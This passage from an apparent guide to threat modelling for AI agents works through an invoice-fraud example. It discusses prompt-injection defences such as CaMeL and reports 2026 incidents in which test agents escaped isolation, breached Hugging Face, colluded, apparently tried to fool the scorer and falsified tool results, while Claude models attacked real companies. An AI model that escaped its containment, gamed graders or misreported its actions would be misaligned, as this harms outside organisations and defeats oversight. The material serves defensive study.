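1. The planning model reads the clerk's request and a description of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the new account number, looks up the supplier and files a proposed change.
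2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and labels it as coming from outside the firm.
3. The second model reads the email and returns an account number. The hidden instruction may deceive this model, but the model has no tools, and the program has no step that changes a telephone number.
4. The interpreter labels the account number as derived from the email. Anything calculated from the number inherits the label.
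5. Before each tool runs, the interpreter checks the firm's policy. An account number from an outside email may go into a proposal but not into the supplier record.
6. The proposal waits for a person, with its label attached.

None of these steps reveals that the account number is false. CaMeL limits the email to starting an enquiry, and the firm still has to get the true number by telephone. When an employee enters the number heard on that call, the interpreter labels it differently, and the policy allows it into the record.

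The firm has to write the policy itself, and a rule that suits one business may block another's routine work. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) includes an example rule that forbids sending money if untrusted data has influenced the recipient or the amount. In the invoice firm, every amount comes from a supplier's invoice, so this rule would block all 1,000 monthly payments. A workable version would take the recipient only from the supplier record and compare the amount with the purchase order.

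CaMeL checks each action only when the agent is about to perform it. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it starts, which can enforce the order of steps or require that something eventually happens. The firm could use it to reject any plan that updates the record before a call, or that puts a request on hold without ever resolving it, which could leave an honest supplier waiting indefinitely.

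### What CaMeL costs and who uses it

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On average across five language models, prompt injections succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on every agent. Without CaMeL, the rate varied widely between models, from 36.1% for the older GPT-4.1 to zero for GPT-5.5. The attacks came from a fixed benchmark, so an adaptive attacker might do better against the unprotected models.

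The remaining attacks all succeeded because one agent put text from an outside source into its message to another, and the second agent treated the whole message as an instruction from its user. A modified version that sends instructions and data through separate channels reduced the success rate to 0.0%. The clerk could cause the same failure by pasting a supplier's email into her request, because the planning model would then treat the fraudster's words as hers.

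Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without any policies on the use of data, so their figures measure how well CaMeL stops an attacker from adding actions, but not how well it keeps a false account number out of a legitimate action.

In a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share that agents completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Separating the channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. The planning model has to write its program before seeing any data, so it cannot adjust when a document has an unexpected form.

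Other tests found larger losses in task completion. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. *Kairos* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed fewer than half of ordinary tasks. Both papers promote a rival design, but *CapLite* (Nakayama, 2026) gives a plausible reason for poor results with weaker models. It tested 15 downloadable models, most of them small, and the programs they wrote for CaMeL failed to run in up to 68% of attempts.

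SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, written from the perspective of the security company Sophos, states that no mainstream agent software, including Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI, had adopted CaMeL. Labelling data by origin has progressed further. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced FIDES, a system for developers using the company's Agent Framework. It labels content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and carries the labels through the agent's tool calls. A firm can therefore buy or build some of CaMeL's protection, but it cannot assume that its current agent has any.

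### What an approver needs

Meta's rule and CaMeL both rely on a person when a request goes beyond the agent's limits. Ditz and colleagues point out that this person becomes a target, because an attacker who defeats the oversight can defeat the whole system. The threat model should therefore record what the approver needs to do their job, just as it would record that a server needs electricity.

Reviewers first need information that the agent did not write. OpenAI recommends showing them the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. A clerk learns much less from a request to "update supplier details" than from one to "send all future payments for Harrow Paper to a new account, requested by an outside email". But an agent that fills in these fields can falsify them, so the payment software should generate them from the action itself. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and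 colleagues, 2026) proves that nobody can reliably attribute an approval to a person if the approval passes through a machine the agent controls, unless the system includes a suitable trusted device.

The approver also needs enough time, even during a flood of forged requests. If the firm caps the number of calls per day and holds the rest, a flood delays changes but does not rush the approver. Requests still unanswered at their deadline should lapse, because automatic approval would reward an attacker for overloading the queue.

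Approvers must be able to refuse even when a manager objects. In the invoice firm, a refusal should stand until someone other than the manager reviews it, and refusing should take no more clicks than approving. The firm can check this by counting refusals. If an approver has refused nothing in a year, not even the test cases with known faults, the approver has no authority to refuse in practice.

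Finally, an approver should receive few requests, because fatigue can make people easier to deceive. Willison notes that CaMeL's designers list user fatigue among its drawbacks, and he cites Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while tired from a flight. Microsoft reports that tracking the origin of data can reduce interruptions, since software can let harmless combinations through without asking anyone.

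### The invoice firm with a separate check

Suppose the firm gives the telephone call to a separate employee, the checker, who does not report to the manager and has not seen the account number in the email. He calls the supplier on the phone number already in the record and enters the account number he hears. The software makes the change only if his entry matches the proposed account number and the clerk has approved the change.

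With high dependence between the agent and the clerk, a forgery had a 2.75% chance of passing both. If the checker independently misses 2% of forgeries (an illustrative figure), the chance per attempt becomes

0.0275 × 0.02 = 0.00055, or 0.055%

Over 20 independent attempts, the fraudster's chance of at least one success falls from 43% to about 1%.

Most of that gain depends on the checker's independence. If the clerk reads him the number from the proposal to save time, and he skips half of his calls, he misses 51% of forgeries and the chance over 20 attempts rises to about 25%. Hiding the number from him takes little effort and protects against this, because he cannot enter a matching number without making the call.

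The next table shows what still holds if one component does as much harm as it can, which was the original question. The 0.055% figure does not show this. The table assumes that the clerk catches nothing when a fraudster controls the agent, and that a corrupt clerk or checker works with the fraudster.

| Component that does its worst | Chance per attempt | Chance over 20 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
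| None | 0.055% | 1% |
| Clerk | 5% × 2% = 0.1% | 2% |
| AI agent | 2% | 33% |
| Checker | 2.75% | 43% |

An adaptive attacker will probably find wording that deceives the agent every time, so the third row describes a determined fraudster better than the first does. The firm can keep him from making 20 attempts by pausing all changes and investigating as soon as the checker learns that a supplier never asked for a change, since this shows that someone is attacking the firm. His total chance of success then cannot exceed 2%, however many emails he sends, as long as the checker is honest. Honest suppliers who have changed banks will have to wait during the investigation.

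The last row shows that the checker has become the most valuable person to corrupt or deceive, so the analyst has to ask how someone could influence the checker.

| Way to influence the checker | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|
| Replace the supplier's telephone number before requesting the change | Confirm every new telephone number by calling the old one |
| Pose as the supplier and offer a "direct line" | Let the software dial the recorded number, so that he cannot choose another |
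| Deceive or bribe whoever answers the supplier's telephone | Send a small first payment, and ask a different contact there whether it arrived |
| Send so many requests that he hurries | Limit the number of calls per day |
| Have a manager press him to finish | Have him report to someone with no interest in a short queue |
| Bribe or threaten him | Choose the checker at random from several employees, and give them a confidential way to report threats |

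Random selection does not help if the fraudster can wait until his accomplice's turn, so the firm should choose the employee after the request arrives. Random selection also means training more people and giving each of them access to supplier records, which increases the number of possible insiders.

As the third row shows, the telephone check can fail even when the checker makes no mistake, because a dishonest employee at the supplier may confirm the fraudster's number. Only the small first payment then limits the loss, and it does so only if someone else at the supplier notices that the money is missing.

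### Whether the agent is still worth having

One objection to such limits is that they stop an agent from doing what made it attractive. SC Media describes trial projects that failed because their agents were too constrained to be useful, and argues that the abilities people want, such as reading private data, understanding outside information and acting on it, are the same ones that are dangerous in combination. Meta concedes that some uses people want will not fit its rule, including background processes in which asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective. Limits can also reduce safety. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work may drive employees to unsupervised tools.

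Much of this objection disappears if the invoice firm limits individual actions rather than the agent as a whole. Suppose the firm makes 1,000 payments a month, and 900 of them go to an account already in the record, match a purchase order and fall below a modest sum. The payment interface can verify all three facts without a language model, so these payments could go out without the clerk's approval. She would examine about five payments a day instead of 50. The agent would have more freedom than in the original design, and she would have more time for the payments that need her attention. Someone would still have to protect the purchase orders, because the interface would now use them to approve payments.

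The losses measured for CaMeL may also be larger than the firm would see on such repetitive work. The firm could write and test one program for ordinary invoices and reuse it every month, whereas the benchmark agents had to plan each task afresh. Peters-Gill and colleagues found smaller losses with stronger models, so the losses may continue to fall. *Kairos* reports a design that completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% for an unprotected agent, but 2.7% of attacks still succeeded and only its own designers have tested it so far.

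The objection holds for work where outside text must determine what happens next. If the firm wanted an agent to read suppliers' complaints and do whatever each one required, no planner could write the program in advance, and a strict policy would block most of the useful actions. *Kairos* completed 37.1% of open-ended tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% for the unprotected agent. The firm could let the agent investigate complaints and draft replies while a person chooses the action. That saves less labour than full automation, and the firm may decide it saves too little to justify an agent for this work.

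## Checking the threat model against tests and incidents

The invoice firm now has a drawing, an assumption about each decision-maker, a list of failures, some estimates and a set of limits. Ditz and colleagues describe the last step of threat modelling as assessing these results and making sure that no important point is missing. A reviewer cannot prove that a list is complete, but can tell that the work is unfinished if any of the following is absent:

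- *A deviation model for every decision-maker.* "The clerk has had training" does not count, because it leaves open what she might still do.
- *A provenance for every input.* This includes inputs that look internal, such as the agent's saved notes and the recorded telephone numbers.
- *An owner and a test for every assumption.* The owner is a named person who has to find out whether the assumption is still true.
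- *A limit for every serious failure that does not rely on the component that failed.* The reviewer crosses out that component, and everything that depends on its word, and looks at what remains.

Monitoring can easily fail the last of these checks. Anthropic used the records of its 2026 incidents, described below, to test monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The monitors would have missed the incident that worried the company most, because they treated the model's claim that it was in a simulation as true.

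For the invoice firm, part of the list of assumptions might look like this:

| Assumption | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot edit the supplier record | An auditor who does not report to the administrator | Use the agent's permissions to try to edit an invented supplier |
| The software dials only recorded numbers | The administrator | Try to enter a different number |
| The checker cannot see the proposed account number | The checker's supervisor | Look at everything on his screen during a test request |
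| The checker misses no more than 2% of forgeries | The checker's supervisor | Send him requests whose right answers the firm knows |

The first three tests take minutes. The fourth would need about 150 test requests without a miss to support the 2% miss rate. The firm has only ten real changes of bank details a month, and if it added five test requests a month, the test would take two and a half years. Thirty requests without a miss would take six months and support a miss rate below about 10%. If the miss rate is 10% rather than 2%, the fraudster's chance of success over 20 independent attempts rises from about 1% to about 5%. The threat model should use the higher miss rate until the firm has better evidence.

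### Attacking the agent

A test of the agent matches the threat model only if the testers are allowed to do whatever the attacker in the model can do. If that attacker is adaptive, the testers must know the defences and see the result of each attempt. The firm should set the number of attempts before the test and report how the testers' success increases with the number of attempts.

In a second test, the tester skips the deception and operates the agent's tools by hand, as if an attacker already controlled the agent. The tester tries to steal as much as possible from a copy of the system with invented suppliers. This checks the limits directly, and the result does not depend on how clever the tester's emails are.

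Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside organisations to test containment in a similar way before they evaluate its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The model first looks for weaknesses in the settings of its closed environment. It then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, and the environment has no internet connection and ideally sits inside a second closed environment.

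### Deceiving staff without harming them

A realistic exercise for the checker might be a call from someone who poses as a supplier and offers a "direct line". Its purpose is to find out whether the procedure survives such a call. Employees did not agree to be targets when they took the job, so the firm needs some rules:

- Staff know that exercises take place, though not when, and their representatives approve the kinds of story in advance.
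- No story involves dismissal, pay, illness or an employee's family, and no exercise uses threats or bribes.
- The testers do not pose as a real supplier without that supplier's consent.
- Managers receive totals without names, and nobody faces discipline for being deceived.
- Someone outside the exercise can stop it, and the testers explain it to the employee soon afterwards.

These rules make the exercise less realistic, because real fraudsters favour the stories that the rules exclude. In the phishing trial at UC San Diego Health, the subject of the message strongly affected how many people clicked. A good result is therefore evidence about the stories used in the exercise, but only weak evidence about crueller ones.

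The firm can test how far a corrupt clerk would get by giving a tester the clerk's permissions. It cannot measure dishonesty by offering the clerk a bribe, because the offer might create the dishonesty it was meant to detect. A discussion with employees can establish whether they would know whom to tell if someone threatened them.

### Seeded errors

Seeded errors, the test payments with known faults that measure the clerk's error probability, can also help to estimate how many real faults got past her. Suppose the firm puts 20 seeded errors into the clerk's queue and she catches 15, or 75%. During the same period she catches 6 real errors. If real errors are as hard to notice as seeded ones, there were probably about 6 / 0.75 = 8, so she missed 2. With only 20 seeds, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 53% to 89%, which puts the number of missed errors between 1 and 5. (The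 figures are illustrative.)

The seeds should cover the different rows of the failure table, because a clerk who catches every wrong digit may still approve changes that no supplier requested. Some seeds should be genuine requests that look odd, because otherwise the clerk could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

A dishonest employee who knows about the seeded tests could claim that a real theft was one of them. Two people should therefore hold the list of seeds, the payment interface should block each seed whatever the clerk decides, and the firm should account for every seed at the end.

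The method also suits other kinds of reviewer. Anthropic reports that people reviewing its training environments sometimes dismissed warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer. Adding known flaws to the review queue would have shown how often reviewers dismissed correct warnings.

### Attacking the agent and the clerk together

Testing the clerk and the agent separately cannot show whether they miss the same forgeries. Sending forgeries through the whole process would show this, but very slowly, because few get past both checks. The two competing estimates for the original design are 0.5% and 2.75%. A quicker method is to run 800 forgeries through a copy of the agent and keep only those it accepts, about 40 if it misses 5%. The firm then mixes these into the clerk's work over several months. She should miss about 4 of them if her check is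 independent of the agent's, and about 22 if it is highly dependent.

A fuller exercise combines the two-email attack, which first replaces the supplier's telephone number, with a call from someone posing as the manager, who asks the clerk to hurry. The testers record which step stopped the attack and what information was decisive. If the clerk stopped it only because she happened to know the supplier's accountant, the procedure has not passed.

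The exercise should continue after someone notices the false request. When a supplier tells the checker that it never asked for a change, he has to pause all other changes, and the firm can time how long that takes. Many people hesitate to stop work on a suspicion. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert about its models to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

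### One source that looked like several: Arup

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer. The employee suspected fraud at first, but then joined a video meeting with people who looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. According to the Hong Kong police, fraudsters had faked everyone else in the meeting. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about $25 million) and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office. Arup later said that the fraud had not compromised its internal systems.

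The failed assumption was that seeing and hearing several familiar people together provides independent confirmation. Whoever sent the message also supplied the meeting, so everyone who appeared in it counted as a single source. Asking whether the person making the request could also have arranged its confirmation would have exposed the error. The same question applies when a clerk checks a suspicious email by calling the phone number in it.

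Software that detects faked video might have helped, but fakes keep getting better. A call to a number from the company's own directory would not have depended on how good the fake was. If that call had failed too, a cap on total payments to new accounts would still have reduced the loss.

### Isolation with a shared service in the middle: Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The test measured how well the agents could exploit software flaws, so OpenAI had switched off some safeguards. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. But they used flaws in a shared store of software packages to reach the internet, then used exposed credentials and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI reports that the agents obtained production credentials and limited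 internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Two employees of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research studied the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

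Several assumptions failed at once. One was that an agent without a direct internet connection cannot reach the internet at all. The store could fetch material from outside and became a confused deputy for agents that could not do so themselves. A reviewer could have asked what each service the agent can reach could do on the agent's behalf.

Another mistaken assumption was that agents in separate environments were isolated from each other. They used the same store, many with the same credentials, and could leave notes there for each other. To check this assumption, a threat modeller can ask what any two agents can both write to. A threat model that assumes each agent deviates only for its own gain would also have missed part of the danger, because METR found agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

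OpenAI's designers also do not seem to have planned for tasks without a permitted solution. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, but OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. A useful question about any agent is what it will do when it cannot succeed within the rules.

Finally, the company's defences assumed that a warning would lead someone to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The company's own chronology includes these:

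- In late May, agents reached the internet through the store. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the same kind of test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, and OpenAI brought a rebuilt version into use with the known route closed.
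- On 7 July, the cyber tests resumed. Agents were on the internet again the next day, by another route.

OpenAI describes agents that were trying to find the answers online, but METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would have left much of that motive in place, while removing the impossible tasks would have weakened it. Limiting what the store could fetch would have helped in either case.

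OpenAI and METR also differ on whether the agents tampered with the evidence. OpenAI saw no attempt that affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on, whereas METR found small-scale falsified tool results in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR's check was not fully independent, because the volume of material forced it to delegate much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. METR could not rule out that the model had misled it.

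### A closed environment that was open: Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during exercises with fictional targets. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, the security company Irregular.

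In the case with the most serious impact, a model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems ran it during the hour or so it was available. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by then had noticed nothing. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out that Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and says it sees no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January 2026, which its first search had missed.

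Both companies had assumed the environment was closed. A reviewer could have asked who had last tried to reach the internet from inside it, and when. Anthropic has since acknowledged that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It now wants testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation.

It also recommends that they phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". A claim can become false without anyone noticing, and an agent that believes it may misinterpret evidence that contradicts it. For the same reason, the sentence "All emails in this mailbox come from verified suppliers" is dangerous in the invoice agent's system prompt.

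Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents within weeks. In July it considered them closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, and was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped when it realised its target was real. It later found that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It also regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their statements. When Anthropic reran the newest model from points in the same transcript, the model usually continued the attack. Its stopping once was therefore weak evidence of good judgement, so a firm should repeat a near miss under test conditions before crediting whatever seemed to prevent the loss.

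### Allowing for hindsight

A long enough list of threats would have included all of these failures. "Fraudster impersonates an executive", "agent reaches the internet" and "test environment has the wrong settings" are obvious entries, so an analyst deserves little credit for listing them. The threat model should be judged on whether the organisation would have ranked them high enough to act, given only what it knew at the time.

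OpenAI had listed the general threat, since its controls were meant to prevent unauthorised connections to outside networks. Before May, it might reasonably have ranked the route through the software store low. By the time the tests resumed on 7 July, it had seen agents use that route and take control of the store, so it already had the evidence to rank the route high. The alert of 27 June is harder to judge without knowing how many similar alerts had been harmless.

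Impersonating an executive to obtain an urgent payment was already a common fraud in 2023, but an analyst at Arup would probably have ranked a faked meeting with several participants low. A threat model organised by techniques could have missed the case. An analyst who started from the authority a payment depends on would have ranked it highly.

In Anthropic's case, an open connection may have seemed unlikely, but checking for one took little effort, and the safety of every test depended on there being none. An assumption like that is worth testing early even if it will probably hold. The models' behaviour would have been harder to foresee, because Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no solution within its scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, and its tests before release had not indicated misbehaviour this severe.

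The invoice firm can more easily judge how well it predicts incidents if it dates its threat ranking and keeps old versions. Suppose it lists 200 threats and acts on the top 10. A random ranking would have a 5% chance of placing the threat behind any given incident in the top 10. If three of the next four incidents come from the top 10, the ranking has done far better than chance, because a random ranking would do at least as well only about once in 2,000 times. The firm should count failed attempts as well as losses, because good safeguards will stop the top threats from causing losses.

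### Signs of weakness and reasons to reopen the model

Some weaknesses are visible without any test. A threat model is probably poor if it gives "human error" as a cause and stops there, or if it rates nearly every threat "medium". Other weaknesses are counting a system prompt as a limit, relying on several checks that all use the same summary, and making a whole department the owner of an assumption. A long period without incidents is weak evidence that a safeguard works if nobody has attacked it. Showing the threat model to the clerk also helps, because the clerk will know if it describes a procedure that nobody follows.

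A sound model goes out of date when the system changes. These events should reopen it:

| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New version of the agent's model | Deviation rates, adaptive attacks and failures it shares with other reviewers |
| New tool or wider permission | The worst the agent can do alone, and every path from outside text to that tool |
| New data source or shared folder | Who can write to it, and which decisions rely on it |
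| New employee, absence or change of manager | Who checks whom, and whether a replacement knows the telephone procedure |
| Sharp rise in workload | Time per approval and the share of seeded errors caught |
| Near miss, or an incident at another organisation | Whether the assumption that failed there also holds up this system |

Such a table can miss small changes, so the firm also needs a fixed date for review, perhaps every six months. OpenAI warns that gaps often arise from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. After an incident, the firm should test whether the same goal can still be reached by another route, as well as whether the repair works. OpenAI closed the route that its agents had used in June, and they found another within days.

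An incident can also become a permanent test. Anthropic built a simulated exercise based on its own incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in it about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The invoice firm could add every forgery it catches to its test cases.
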